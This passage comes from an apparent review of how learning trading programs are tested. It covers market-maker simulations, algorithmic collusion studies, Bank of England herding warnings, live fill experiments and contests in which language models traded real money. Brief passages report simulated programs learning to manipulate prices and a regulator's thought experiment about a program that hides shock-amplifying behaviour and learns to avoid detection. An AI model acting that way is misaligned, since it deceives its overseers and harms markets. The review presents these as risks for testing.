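After this failure, the researchers tested a controller that could trade with the predictions, trade against them or hold the cautious portfolio. It controlled only 20 per cent of the capital and could trade with or against the predictions only if recent completed trades supported that choice. It ignored the predictions entirely in 62 per cent of its decisions and finished 0.16 per cent below the cautious portfolio. Removing the requirement for supporting evidence reduced this shortfall to 0.11 per cent, so the requirement did not help on these data. In artificial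 markets with a real signal that changed direction, the controller made money, whereas always trading with the signal lost money on average. The controller's safeguards limit only losses from using the predictions. The cautious portfolio was itself fully invested in shares and at one point fell by 37 per cent.

### Rivals that come and go

Fernández Vicente varied the number of competitors a learned market maker faced in the ABIDES simulator. It traded against 0, 5, 1, 7, 1, 7, 5 and then 0 rivals of its own type, usually for 50 two-hour sessions at a time.

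The market maker used multi-objective learning, with separate neural networks for profit and inventory and a weight that set how much each counted. An earlier experiment in the thesis compared this design with two that combined both aims in a single reward. Across all the weights tested, 15 results were not beaten on both profit and inventory by any other result. Seven came from the separate networks, six from one single-reward design and two from the other, so the separate networks had only a slight advantage. A firm could give inventory more weight when the market became riskier, but it would need a separately trained agent for each weight. Giving the agent moving averages to help it recognise price trends made its results worse.

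For the changing market, profit counted for 90 per cent of the reward. The table shows the average reward, with the variation over five runs in brackets.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy, trained without rivals | 3,240 (114) |
| Continual retraining, faster learning | 1,923 (617) |
| Continual retraining, slower learning | 3,432 (1,007) |
| Retraining that protects what mattered earlier | 3,823 (292) |
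| Retraining with 30 sessions of random actions after each change | 156 (229) |
| Four policies, taking turns of random length | 4,170 (166) |
| Four policies, with more time for recent winners | 4,747 (441) |
| The best policy for each situation, with perfect switching | 5,254 (100) |

Retraining with faster learning did much worse than leaving the policy fixed. The new experience overwrote what the network had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Retraining with slower learning did slightly better than the fixed policy on average, but results varied too much between runs to establish an advantage. The protective method, which limits changes to the parts of the network that mattered most in earlier training, clearly beat the fixed policy at only one of the three strengths tested, and a firm wouldn't know in advance which strength to choose.

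Exploration used up almost all of the reward here, although in theory a learner has to keep exploring a changing market. The average includes the 30 random sessions, but the thesis found little improvement after them. This version also had to be told when the number of rivals changed.

The most successful practical method used a library of four policies, trained against 0, 1, 5 and 7 rivals. Every few sessions it gave each policy a short trial, then gave more time to those with better recent results. It needed no warning of a change. However, the test used the same four situations the policies had trained in, while the fixed policy had trained in only one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the library would perform against a new kind of competitor.

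Letting the four policies take turns at random achieved about 60 per cent of the library's advantage over the fixed policy, so much of the gain didn't depend on recognising the situation. It is unclear why random turns helped, because the four policies averaged only about 2,800 when used alone. According to the thesis, longer turns let a policy carry out its plans. This could explain why long turns did better than a random choice at every step, but not why alternating did better than any one policy. The simulated market was also very easy to profit in, with even the fixed policy gaining an average of about 14 per cent in a two-hour session.

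### Retraining, regime detection and worst-case training

A simple example shows how the main responses to change can fail. Suppose tight quotes earn $1,000 on a calm day and lose $4,000 on a turbulent one, while wide quotes earn $300 on a calm day and $100 on a turbulent one. If one day in ten is turbulent, tight quotes average $500 a day and wide quotes average $280.

A firm that retrains every month might choose whichever quote would have done better over the previous 20 trading days. It will choose the wide quote if at least three of those days were turbulent. If days are independent and the odds of turbulence haven't changed, this happens by chance in about a third of months, and the firm's average profit drops from $500 to $429 a day. If turbulence does become more common, the firm may keep quoting tight until the next retraining. Using a longer period of data would make mistaken switches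 to the wide quote less frequent but slow the response to a real change.

With regime detection, the firm tries to identify the current state of the market and apply a policy that suits it. With perfect detection, it would earn $910 a day. A detector usually needs data from some unusual trading first, so suppose it is always one day late. If turbulent days come in runs of five, the firm still earns $814 a day. If they come one at a time, the firm quotes tight on every turbulent day and wide on the calm day that follows, and earns only $430 a day, less than if it ignored regimes and always quoted tight.

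Le Grice (2026) points out two further problems with regime detection in *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*. A wrong classification leads to the wrong policy, and tuning a policy for each past regime can overfit it to conditions that may never return. Le Grice instead chose one group of settings that worked across three past regimes. The best model had a Sharpe ratio of 2.44 on large American stocks in 2025. A single year of results gives that ratio a standard error of about 1 and can't show how the model would do in a regime unlike the three used for tuning.

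Worst-case training gives up some profit in normal conditions to limit losses in bad ones. In the example, the wide quote has the better worst result, but using it every day costs the firm $220 a day while the odds stay the same. A less extreme version limits how much more common each past state can become, and Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, calls this limit Λ. If Λ is 4, a state that made up 10 per cent of the past can make up as much as 40 per cent of the future. At 40 per cent, tight quotes would lose an average of $1,000 a day, and wide quotes would earn $220.

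The choice depends heavily on Λ. Wide quotes are better once more than about 14.6 per cent of days are turbulent, so raising Λ from 1.4 to 1.5 switches the firm's choice from tight quotes to wide ones. Li proves that past data can't identify the right value, because Λ describes the future, so the firm has to assume one. No finite value protects against a state that has never occurred, because any multiple of zero is zero. The ranges that limit an adversary in training are assumptions of the same kind.

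### Switching only with enough evidence

However a firm produces a new policy, it has to decide whether to replace the current one. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, developed a test for this decision in a changing environment. For both the new policy and the current one, the test uses importance sampling to estimate how the policy would have done in each past period, fits a curve through these estimates and extends the curve to the next period.

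Suppose the estimates for a candidate policy fall steadily from $130 an hour in week one to $60 in week eight, while the current policy stays at $70. The candidate's average of $95 is higher, but if the trend continues, its estimate will be $50 in week nine. A firm that relied on the average would switch to the candidate too late, like the investors who bought strategies launched after unusually good conditions.

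The method also requires the lower confidence limit of the candidate's forecast to be above the upper limit of the current policy's before the firm switches. If the candidate's forecast is $90 plus or minus $15 and the current policy's is $70 plus or minus $10, the firm doesn't switch, because $75 is below $80. Chandak and colleagues use one part of the data to find the candidate and another to test it, so they don't judge it on the results that led them to select it.

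The forecast relies on each policy's performance changing smoothly, which a gradually changing market doesn't guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each later reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, so the largest possible total is 100. Chandak and colleagues show that if the market's response probabilities shift by a total of 0.001 between sessions, a policy's performance can change by up to 9.9. They therefore assume that performance itself follows a smooth curve, and they say the method doesn't apply to sudden breaks, such as damage to a robot. A surprise announcement or a rival's new program could cause a similar break in a market.

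They also assume that the policy's past actions don't cause the change, which rules out markets that adapt to the policy's own trading. The logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action, and even then importance sampling can give very wide intervals. With intervals that wide, the firm will rarely switch policies and may keep using one that has begun to lose money. To avoid this, it can add withdrawing from the market as a candidate. A market maker with no inventory earns $0 by withdrawing, so the firm needs to forecast only the current policy's profit. After a sudden break, though, that forecast may still be positive when the policy is already losing money.

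## Experiments with several learning traders in one market

The test by Chandak and colleagues for switching policies assumes that a policy's own trading doesn't change the market. This assumption fails when competitors are learning too, because each program's trades become part of what the others learn from. A policy can do well against recorded orders or competitors that never adapt, but behave quite differently alongside other learners. In several simulations, learning programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating, often because they stopped exploring too soon.

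### Market makers that stop undercutting

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) simulates two market makers selling an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. A million clients arrive one at a time, each wanting one share. A client's valuation is the asset's true value plus a random personal amount with a standard deviation of 5. Clients are therefore more likely to buy when the asset is worth 4, which exposes the market makers to adverse selection. Each client buys at the lower of the two prices unless it exceeds her valuation, and the market makers split the sale if they quote the same price.

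The competitive price is 2.68. The asset is worth 2 on average, but the shares that clients buy at this price are worth 2.68 on average. In standard theory, two sellers are enough to reach this price, because either could take all the business by slightly undercutting any higher price.

The programs start with no knowledge of the market. Each one keeps an estimate of the profit from each of 139 possible prices. After every client, it updates the estimate for the price it just used to 99 per cent of the old estimate plus 1 per cent of the new profit. It then picks either the price with the highest estimate or a random one. The chance of a random pick starts near 100 per cent and halves about every 8,700 clients, so each program makes about 12,500 random picks, an average of about 90 per price.

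Colliard and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times. In every run, both programs ended at the same price, which was above the competitive one. The average price was 4.97. That is 2.97 above the asset's average value, more than four times the competitive markup of 0.68.

Each program would have earned more by undercutting the other. At a shared price of 5, each earns an average of 0.30 per client. A program that cut its price to 4.9 would earn an average of 0.59 if the other stayed at 5, but individual results vary widely: about 70 per cent of clients would still leave without buying, and the rest would bring a profit of either 0.9 or 4.9. The calculation used earlier to compare two quotes shows that a program would need about 210 trials of each price to detect the difference reliably. It makes only about 90 random trials of each, plus some early ones caused by high starting estimates,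 and the competitor's price keeps changing. As prices fall, undercutting also becomes less profitable, so its advantage is harder to detect, and by then the programs have almost stopped exploring.

The researchers also fixed one market maker's price at 5 and let only the other learn. It usually learned to undercut, most often ending at a price of 4.9. A firm that tested the program against this fixed-price competitor would conclude that it competes well, yet two copies of the program leave the price near 5.

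These programs have no memory of past prices, so they can't punish a competitor for cutting its price. The high prices come from how the programs learn. When Colliard and colleagues kept the exploration rate above a minimum, prices became much more competitive. But firms may have little reason to do this. In a version where each firm chose its program's settings, a firm that explored for longer earned more at first, but its competitor then learned to lower its price too, and both ended up worse off. The firms therefore kept exploration limited.

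The programs also responded unevenly to changes in risk. After training the programs, the researchers widened the gap between the asset's two possible values from 4 to 7 for 1,000 clients. The average spread, measured from the asset's average value, rose from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients. When they narrowed the gap to 1 instead, the spread didn't change. A wider gap lowers profits, which reduces a program's estimate for its current price until another price has a higher estimate, whereas the higher profits from a narrower gap only raise the estimate for the current price. A tester should therefore check how a policy responds to lower volatility as well as higher.

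### Informed traders that hold back

Traders who know more than the market face a similar problem, since each one's orders move the price and reduce the others' profits. Suppose an asset is worth $1 more than its current price, two traders know this, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys a third of a unit, the price rises by 67 cents, and each earns 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11.1 cents. If they act as a cartel, each buys a quarter of a unit, the price rises by only 50 cents, and each earns 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5 cents.

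Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two learning programs in this position. The programs traded alongside a market maker, investors who ignore information about the asset's value, and noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to that value. When there was little noise trading and many investors who ignore information, the programs' profits were about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. That was only about 10 per cent above the competitive level, because even a full cartel would earn just 12.5 per cent more than competitive traders. Prices also reflected less of what the informed traders knew, so other investors could learn less from them.

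In this setting, the programs learned to respond to each other through the price. Each one observed the previous period's price and asset value. The researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, which raised its profit and lowered the other's. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less, and then they gradually returned to trading cautiously. The programs had therefore learned to trade aggressively after an unusually large price move, which makes it costly for either of them to abandon cautious trading. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the reaction to prices sustained it.

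When there was a lot of noise trading, the programs still earned more than the competitive profit, but they no longer reacted to each other. The cause was a version of the problem that Fan and Glynn describe, in which a learner abandons a good action after bad early results. When noise traders happened to push the price against a large order, the program stopped placing large orders. A lucky result did less lasting damage, because the program kept placing the same order and later results corrected its estimate of the profit. Large orders had the most variable profits, so the programs were most likely to abandon those. Both programs therefore traded too cautiously, and each earned more because the other did.

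Offline programs tend to overrate actions missing from their data, such as quoting into an announcement, whereas the learners here underrate actions they tried and gave up. A single learner normally loses money by making this mistake, but when several learners make it together, their profits can rise. A firm that looks only at profit may therefore not notice the problem.

### Objections to the collusion experiments

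Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The wording matters less for testing than for deciding whether anybody broke the law, because the programs make the same trades whatever their behavior is called.

A stronger objection is that both studies used very simple learners, with tables of estimates instead of neural networks. Better learners could change the results in either direction. More exploration made Colliard and colleagues' market makers more competitive, but Dou and colleagues report that giving programs a longer record of the market's history strengthens the pattern of cautious trading backed by aggressive responses.

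The main experiments also had only two learners. Colliard and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to ten learners and found that spreads narrowed steadily as the number grew. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same algorithm and settings. They argue that real firms may also end up with similar programs, partly because many build on the same underlying models. They add that firms may avoid better algorithms because competitors would adopt them too, leaving little profit for anyone. The second argument seems weaker because each firm would have to give up an immediate gain and trust its competitors to do the same.

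Training in Dou and colleagues' experiments took from about 20 million to 50 billion trading periods, or about three and a half to 8,500 years at one period a second during normal US trading hours. Firms could train much faster in a simulator, but they would need accurate copies of their competitors' programs to learn the same responses. Training time is a weaker objection to the market-making experiment, where the average price settled after roughly 20,000 clients.

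Both markets were also highly simplified. Colliard and colleagues' market makers only sell, have no inventory risk and learn the asset's true value after every client. The size of the markup in their experiment is therefore a poor guide to the markup on an exchange, although learning from noisy profits would still be difficult there.

### Informed orders and market makers' profits

*The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) used a more detailed market, with an order book, queues and market orders that arrive in bursts. Four kinds of market maker learned to trade together. Two were strongly averse to holding inventory and two were less so, and one of each pair received a noisy estimate of the asset's true value. During training, a network with access to the whole market evaluated their decisions, but each market maker had to trade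 using only its own information.

The experiment varied the share of informed traders among those sending market orders. Informed traders buy more often when the price is below the asset's true value and sell more often when it is above. The table gives the four market makers' combined average profit per session, in the simulation's own units.

| Share of informed traders | Low volatility | High volatility |
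|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 14.0 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.8 |

With few informed traders, the price could drift far from the asset's true value and then reverse suddenly, leaving market makers with large losing positions. With more informed traders, their orders corrected the price before the gap grew large. Market makers still lost money on individual trades with informed traders but faced fewer of these reversals.

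Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin conclude that profits generally rise with the share of informed traders. However, most of the increase comes as the share goes from 1 to 10 per cent. At high volatility, profits then mostly fell until the share was above 90 per cent, and they jumped from 2.7 to 12.8 between 99 and 100 per cent. Each result averages 400 test sessions, so chance variation between sessions can't easily explain the jump. Differences between training runs probably can explain it, and they make the other high-volatility results hard to interpret.

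When the researchers varied conditions during the sessions, combined profits still tended to rise with the share of informed traders. The relationship was weakest when conditions changed at irregular times and the market makers weren't told. The researchers say they haven't closely calibrated the model to real order books.

An earlier study by Barucci and colleagues found the opposite, that a larger share of informed traders hurts a market maker. In that model, the price followed a path that trades couldn't affect, so informed orders caused adverse selection without making the price more accurate. If Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin's explanation is right, a simulator in which trades can't affect the price can mislead a firm about whether informed traders will raise or lower its policy's profits.

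### Learned manipulation

When a market reacts to a policy's orders, the policy can also profit by moving prices, as Tsaknaki and colleagues' program learned to do in simulation. That experiment had one learner and a simple rule for market impact, so it provides little evidence about how often a program would learn to do this on a real exchange.

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes a more dangerous possibility, that a program might learn it earns the most in unstable markets and begin to make shocks worse. It could behave normally on ordinary days, so the firm would discover the problem only when a shock arrived. Hall suggests that firms train such programs to follow the regulators' rules, then check that they have learned to comply and not merely to avoid detection. He also recommends testing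 programs among other learning agents and searching for conditions in which they would amplify a shock. He presents all this as a thought experiment.

In a replay without market impact, the recorded traders send the same orders whatever the program does. Trying to influence them earns no reward, so the program can't learn to manipulate prices there. The replay also can't reveal manipulation that a program learned elsewhere. The tester would see some orders that earn nothing or lose a little, and might dismiss them as a minor inefficiency. A clean result is therefore no evidence that the program won't manipulate a real market.

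The risk is greater if the program keeps learning after launch, because the real exchange may be the first market to respond to its orders. Testing in a reactive simulator can reveal the behaviour before launch if the firm examines the orders as well as the profits.

### Herding and the Bank of England's warnings

Learning programs can cause trouble together even if they don't influence one another. Suppose five market makers each withdraw their quotes on 2 per cent of days. If they decide independently, all five will be absent on the same day about once in 300 million days. If they all run the same policy on the same data, this will happen on 2 per cent of days, or about five times a year. Each firm would probably count its withdrawals as good risk control, because it tests its policy as if the other market makers were still quoting.

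Hall warned of this kind of similarity in May 2024. He expects firms to eventually agree on the best way to build trading models and then have little financial reason to fund different ones. The market might then work efficiently in normal times but react badly to surprises. He acknowledges that new models could instead make the market more diverse, at least at first. He also warned that programs could learn to collude, citing Dou and colleagues' simulations.

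He said these were future risks that he wasn't seeing in the market. As evidence, he cited a survey by the Dutch financial regulator in which trading firms reported using machine learning widely, but mostly in simple statistical models that predict short-term prices from features such as the balance of orders in the book. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning was promising for the future. He was worried by the precedent of the flash crash, in which selling by high-frequency firms sets off more selling.

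In April 2026, the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it was already testing the risks of AI through scenarios and simulations, and rejected the committee's accusation that it was waiting to see what happened. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the tests would focus on herding.

In a speech that June, *Agents of change*, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same event, especially if their goals have drifted from the ones they were given (Breeden, 2026). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. They are also considering possible remedies, such as adding public policy goals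 to agents' training objectives.

Despite her warning, Breeden said, based on a review by practitioners, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly, and she questioned whether rules written before autonomous agents existed would be sufficient. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, describes her doubt about the rules as a potential change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Her remarks don't mean that the Bank had found programs colluding or herding.

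### Evidence from real markets

There is very little direct evidence from real markets. Goldstein (2026) told the European Central Bank's 2026 forum that limited data make studies of real markets difficult, and gave this as a reason to experiment with simulated traders. Dou and colleagues mention a remark by Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input. His remark doesn't show how often this happens or how much it costs other investors.

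The closest statistical evidence comes from Brogaard and Garriott (2019), who found that spreads on Canadian shares narrowed gradually as more high-frequency market makers entered. Colliard and colleagues point out that their simulated learners produce the same pattern, which standard theory doesn't predict. This match is weak evidence of learning, because trading algorithms followed fixed rules until recently. New entrants may also have narrowed spreads because, for example, they were faster or had lower costs than existing firms.

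Researchers could also check whether real spreads respond to risk as unevenly as those of the simulated market makers. But human dealers and rule-based programs might produce the same pattern, so researchers would need to know which accounts run learning programs, and exchange data seldom include that information.

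## Trials with real money

Trading on a real exchange shows whether an order fills, at what price, and how other traders react, all of which can only be estimated in replays and simulators. But mistakes there lose real money. Firms therefore usually run a new policy without letting it send orders, then allow very small orders, and gradually increase the size if the results remain good.

### From no orders to full size

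In the first stage, which traders call shadow or paper trading, the policy receives live data and makes decisions, but no orders reach the exchange. This stage mainly tests the software. The firm can record the day's data, replay it in its simulator that evening and check that the policy makes the same decisions. A difference usually points to an error, such as an input that arrives later in live trading than it did in the training data.

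Shadow trading also prevents a policy from using knowledge of the future. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest in which language models traded American shares and funds every hour from November 2025, each with $10,000 in simulated money. But as Xu and colleagues point out, live data don't show how simulated orders would have executed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, ran language models in both paper and live trading. Every paper order went through, but the exchange frequently rejected live orders because nobody would trade at the model's price.

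A firm can measure real delays, fees and fills with very small orders, but it learns little about market impact from them. In the earlier example of the square-root law, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume moved the price by 10 basis points. An order for 0.01 per cent would move it by only 1. If unrelated price moves have a standard deviation of 200 basis points, the firm needs about 310,000 of the small orders to detect their impact reliably, but only about 3,100 of the large ones. Even if it measured the small orders' impact perfectly, it couldn't work out the cost of the large ones without knowing how impact grows with size. If impact grew in proportion to size, the large order would move the price by 100 basis points instead of 10.

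The firm therefore has to measure impact again each time it increases its order size. The square-root law predicts that orders four times as large will move the price twice as far. If they move it three times as far, the firm has a reason to stop increasing its order size before the error becomes expensive.

Gradual growth is much less useful against rare disasters. If a disaster happens on one day in 250, a 20-day stage has only an 8 per cent chance of including one. A firm that goes through three such stages has about a 79 per cent chance of reaching full size without experiencing a disaster. Its first one will then come when its positions are largest, so it needs a position limit that doesn't loosen just because the trial went well.

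### Live orders and their fills

Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, used real orders to measure what backtests have to assume. They traded Binance's Bitcoin perpetual, a futures contract with no expiry date. For a week in February 2024, their program kept one order of the smallest permitted size at the best bid and another at the best offer. The program replaced an order whenever the order filled or the price moved away. It placed 232,897 orders, of which 127,051 filled. In a second experiment that August, the program sent a buy order and a sell order every ten seconds for ten days. Of these 172,800 orders, 95,998 filled, and the results were essentially the same.

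The program used no forecast, so its fill rates are easier to interpret than those of other traders' orders. About half of its orders filled when the two queues were the same length and the spread was one tick. An earlier study of other traders' orders found a rate below 2 per cent in the same situation. Those traders chose when to place and cancel their orders, often for reasons an outsider can't see, so their fill rate is a poor guide to a new policy's.

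The chance of a fill ranged from about 30 per cent, when the order joined a long queue and the opposite queue was short, to more than 90 per cent when the lengths were reversed. A short queue of buyers facing a long queue of sellers usually means that the price is about to fall, so a buy order is most likely to fill when it is also likely to lose money. Over the five seconds after a fill, the average order lost about 0.8 basis points, or 0.3 after the rebate of 0.5 that Binance pays its most favoured customers.

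Results also depended on the order's place in the queue. Binance's public data don't include queue position, but the exchange lists the orders that each trade fills in sequence, with identifiers, so the researchers could find their own orders. The table shows the average return in basis points one second after a fill, before the rebate.

| Queue on the order's side | Opposite queue | Order in the front tenth | Order in the last quarter |
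|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | −0.06 | −0.78 |
| Long | Long | −0.30 | −1.16 |
| Short | Short | −0.56 | −0.68 |
| Short | Long | −0.54 | −0.76 |

In long queues, the difference between the front and the back was 0.7 to 0.9 basis points, more than the rebate. A backtest that fills the policy's order with the next market order effectively puts that order at the front every time. Albers and colleagues criticise several published studies for doing this. They also object to Spooner and Savani's assumption that cancellations are spread evenly through the queue, although their experiment doesn't measure how much error this assumption causes.

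The researchers reconstructed a basic market-making strategy from the same orders. It quotes at both best prices and, after one quote fills, keeps only the other side open until its inventory returns to zero. It lost almost 60 per cent in a little over three days, even with the rebate. If fills were unrelated to price moves, as the Avellaneda-Stoikov model assumes, the strategy would have earned the spread and two rebates on each pair of trades. DeLise had found the same problem in Treasury futures using simulated fills, and the live result from a very different market makes that finding more credible.

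Such an experiment can be cheap. If each order were worth $100, a loss of 0.3 basis points on 127,051 fills would come to about $380. A firm that paid a fee of 2 basis points instead of receiving the rebate would lose about $3,600.

Albers and colleagues then trained a model on the first half of the week to predict when the price would move against the imbalance in the book. In the second half, a strategy that quoted only when the predicted probability of such a move exceeded 24 per cent gained 0.71 basis points per pair of trades. Without two rebates worth 1 basis point in total, it would have lost 0.29. The researchers tried many thresholds on the same three and a half days and reconstructed the strategy's trades from the existing orders, so the gain still needs a live test.

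### Randomised comparisons of execution algorithms

A bank or asset manager can compare two execution algorithms by assigning each incoming order to one of them at random. Some asset managers do this with an "algo wheel", software that distributes orders among brokers' algorithms. Firms rarely publish the results.

Suppose easy orders cost 5 basis points to execute and hard ones cost 25, whichever algorithm handles them. If the two kinds are equally common and traders send 80 per cent of the hard orders and 20 per cent of the easy ones to algorithm A, A will appear to cost 21 basis points and B only 9. Assigning orders at random removes this difference because each algorithm gets a similar mixture. The costs are still noisy, though, and if their standard deviation is 50 basis points, finding a true difference of 2 takes about 9,800 orders per algorithm by the calculation used earlier.

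The firm also has to count the orders that an algorithm fails to finish. For example, an algorithm that buys only when the price falls might save 10 basis points on half of its orders. On the other half, the price rises, the algorithm buys nothing, and the client later pays 20 basis points more. The completed orders show a saving of 10 basis points, but the average across all orders is a cost of 5.

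Orders can also interfere with one another. If both algorithms buy the same stock on the same morning, each raises the other's costs, so an aggressive algorithm may look better partly because it made the other's purchases more expensive. The firm can randomly assign whole days or stocks to each algorithm instead, but this leaves far fewer independent comparisons.

### Language models trading real funds

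Since late 2025, several organisers have let language models trade with real money in public. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the American research lab Nof1. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the aim was to test whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance and no special training.

The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts, with leverage of up to 20 times. They had the same instructions and market data, and no access to news. Reports identify the same two winners but give different losses for the other four. The table compares the returns in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) with those implied by the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

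| Model | Return, Sina | Return, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 22% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also reports that OpenAI's model lost 63 per cent. On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost between 28 and 30 per cent.

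Trading costs probably explain part of the losses. Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen made 43. If an account takes positions of $20,000 and pays 0.05 per cent to open each one and again to close it, each position costs $20 in fees. At that rate, 43 positions cost $860 and 238 cost $4,760, almost half of the starting capital.

Luck could easily have decided the ranking. If cryptocurrency prices have a daily standard deviation of 3 per cent and an account always holds five times its capital, its return over 17 days has a standard deviation of roughly 60 percentage points. The gap between Qwen and DeepSeek was 17 points. The contest also had no account that simply held Bitcoin, so readers can't tell how much of a model's return came from its choices and how much from the direction of the market. Claude hardly ever bet on falling prices, so its result would depend heavily on whether the market rose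 or fell during the contest.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated traders that made random choices, with similar leverage and trading frequency. Around 27 October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, about 10 per cent of the random traders had done as well as the leader. The contest had six entrants, and if their results were independent, the chance that at least one of six random traders would do that well is 47 per cent. The real accounts traded the same few coins, so the exact figure is uncertain, but such a lead was still weak evidence of skill.

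Nof1 held another round, Season 1.5, over two weeks in late 2025. Eight models, including Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2, traded tokens that follow American technology shares. Each model had a $10,000 account in each of four contests, for a total of $320,000. One contest had no special conditions, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one allowed high leverage. A Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that together the accounts lost about a third of the money.

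Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35 per cent in the contest that showed rivals' results and 12 per cent across all four. If the 12 per cent is a simple average, its other three accounts gained less than 5 per cent on average. Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen, which had won the first season with only 43 trades, made 1,418 with the same instructions as Grok. Each model's four accounts provide less evidence than four independent trials would, because they all traded the same shares in the same two weeks.

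Prediction Arena ran for longer, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to use on the American exchange Kalshi, where they bet on events such as elections, the weather and share indices. The models traded without leverage and with at most 15 per cent of an account in any one market. The returns for the last 23 days can be calculated from the other two columns.

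| Model | Trades | First 34 days | Last 23 days | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

The two models that lost most in the first period lost least in the second, perhaps because they then put less money at risk. They finished last only because of their early losses. A firm that picked Grok 4.20 after 34 days would have lost 16 per cent in the next 23 days. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate first predictions matter most to a model's success, but six accounts are too few to establish this.

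The losses don't necessarily mean the models forecast badly. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents on these exchanges. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 immediately loses 4 per cent, even if its forecast was as good as the market's. On another exchange, Polymarket, where the models could choose any event, they lost an average of only 1.1 per cent over four weeks. Grok 4.20 lost money there even though it won 71 per cent of its settled bets. It made only 18 trades, and Grok 4.1 Fast made none, so the smaller average loss may be partly due to trading less.

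The same pattern appears across 11 market contests counted by the blog Flat Circle and cited by ThinkAdvisor. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, so someone who read only about the winners would overestimate how well the models usually did.

Running each model many times would show how much its decisions vary, but as Xu and colleagues note, reruns don't create independent market histories. A fair ranking requires testing over many separate periods, and developers usually replace a model before it has traded through that many. They have already released successors to the models in these contests, so the results are weak evidence of what language models can do in late 2026. Season 2 of Alpha Arena, which would add web search and longer reasoning, had not started by 27 November 2026, according to Sina.

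Public contests may also understate what is possible. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that the models lack the research and execution quality available at a good hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that anyone whose trading agent starts to work will keep quiet about it.

### Learning from clients' orders

Nof1 funded its own contests, and a proprietary trading firm also pays for its own experiments. But when a broker's program tries a bad action while executing a client's order, the client gets a worse price, and the broker still earns its commission and learns from the result.

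Suppose a broker handles $1 billion of client orders a day and lets its program explore on 5 per cent of that volume, at an average extra cost of 3 basis points. The clients lose $15,000 a day. Some will recover their share through better execution later, but a client who places one large order and leaves has paid for improvements that benefit others.

The objection is weaker when the broker is comparing two algorithms that both look good, because if nobody knows which is better, assigning a client to one at random costs that client nothing on average. The objection is much stronger when the program tries actions that the broker already expects to be worse, especially since brokers usually have a legal duty to seek the best available result for each client.

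A broker can test exploratory actions with its own money first. It can also guarantee clients a benchmark price, such as the day's average, and absorb any difference between that and the price it gets. In both cases the broker pays for what it learns, so it has a reason to keep the experiments small. Asking clients for consent is fair only if they know roughly what the exploration will cost, and the broker is experimenting partly to find that out.

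The question may soon affect individual investors. ThinkAdvisor reports that Nof1's main business is a system that lets them build their own trading agents. Its founder, Jay Azhang, says that simply giving a language model money to trade is "not a thing yet". If these agents make expensive mistakes, customers will bear the losses, while Nof1 could learn from the results.

### Stopping after a bad run

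A firm needs a stopping point for any trial with real money, but stopping because of bad results changes how the results should be interpreted.

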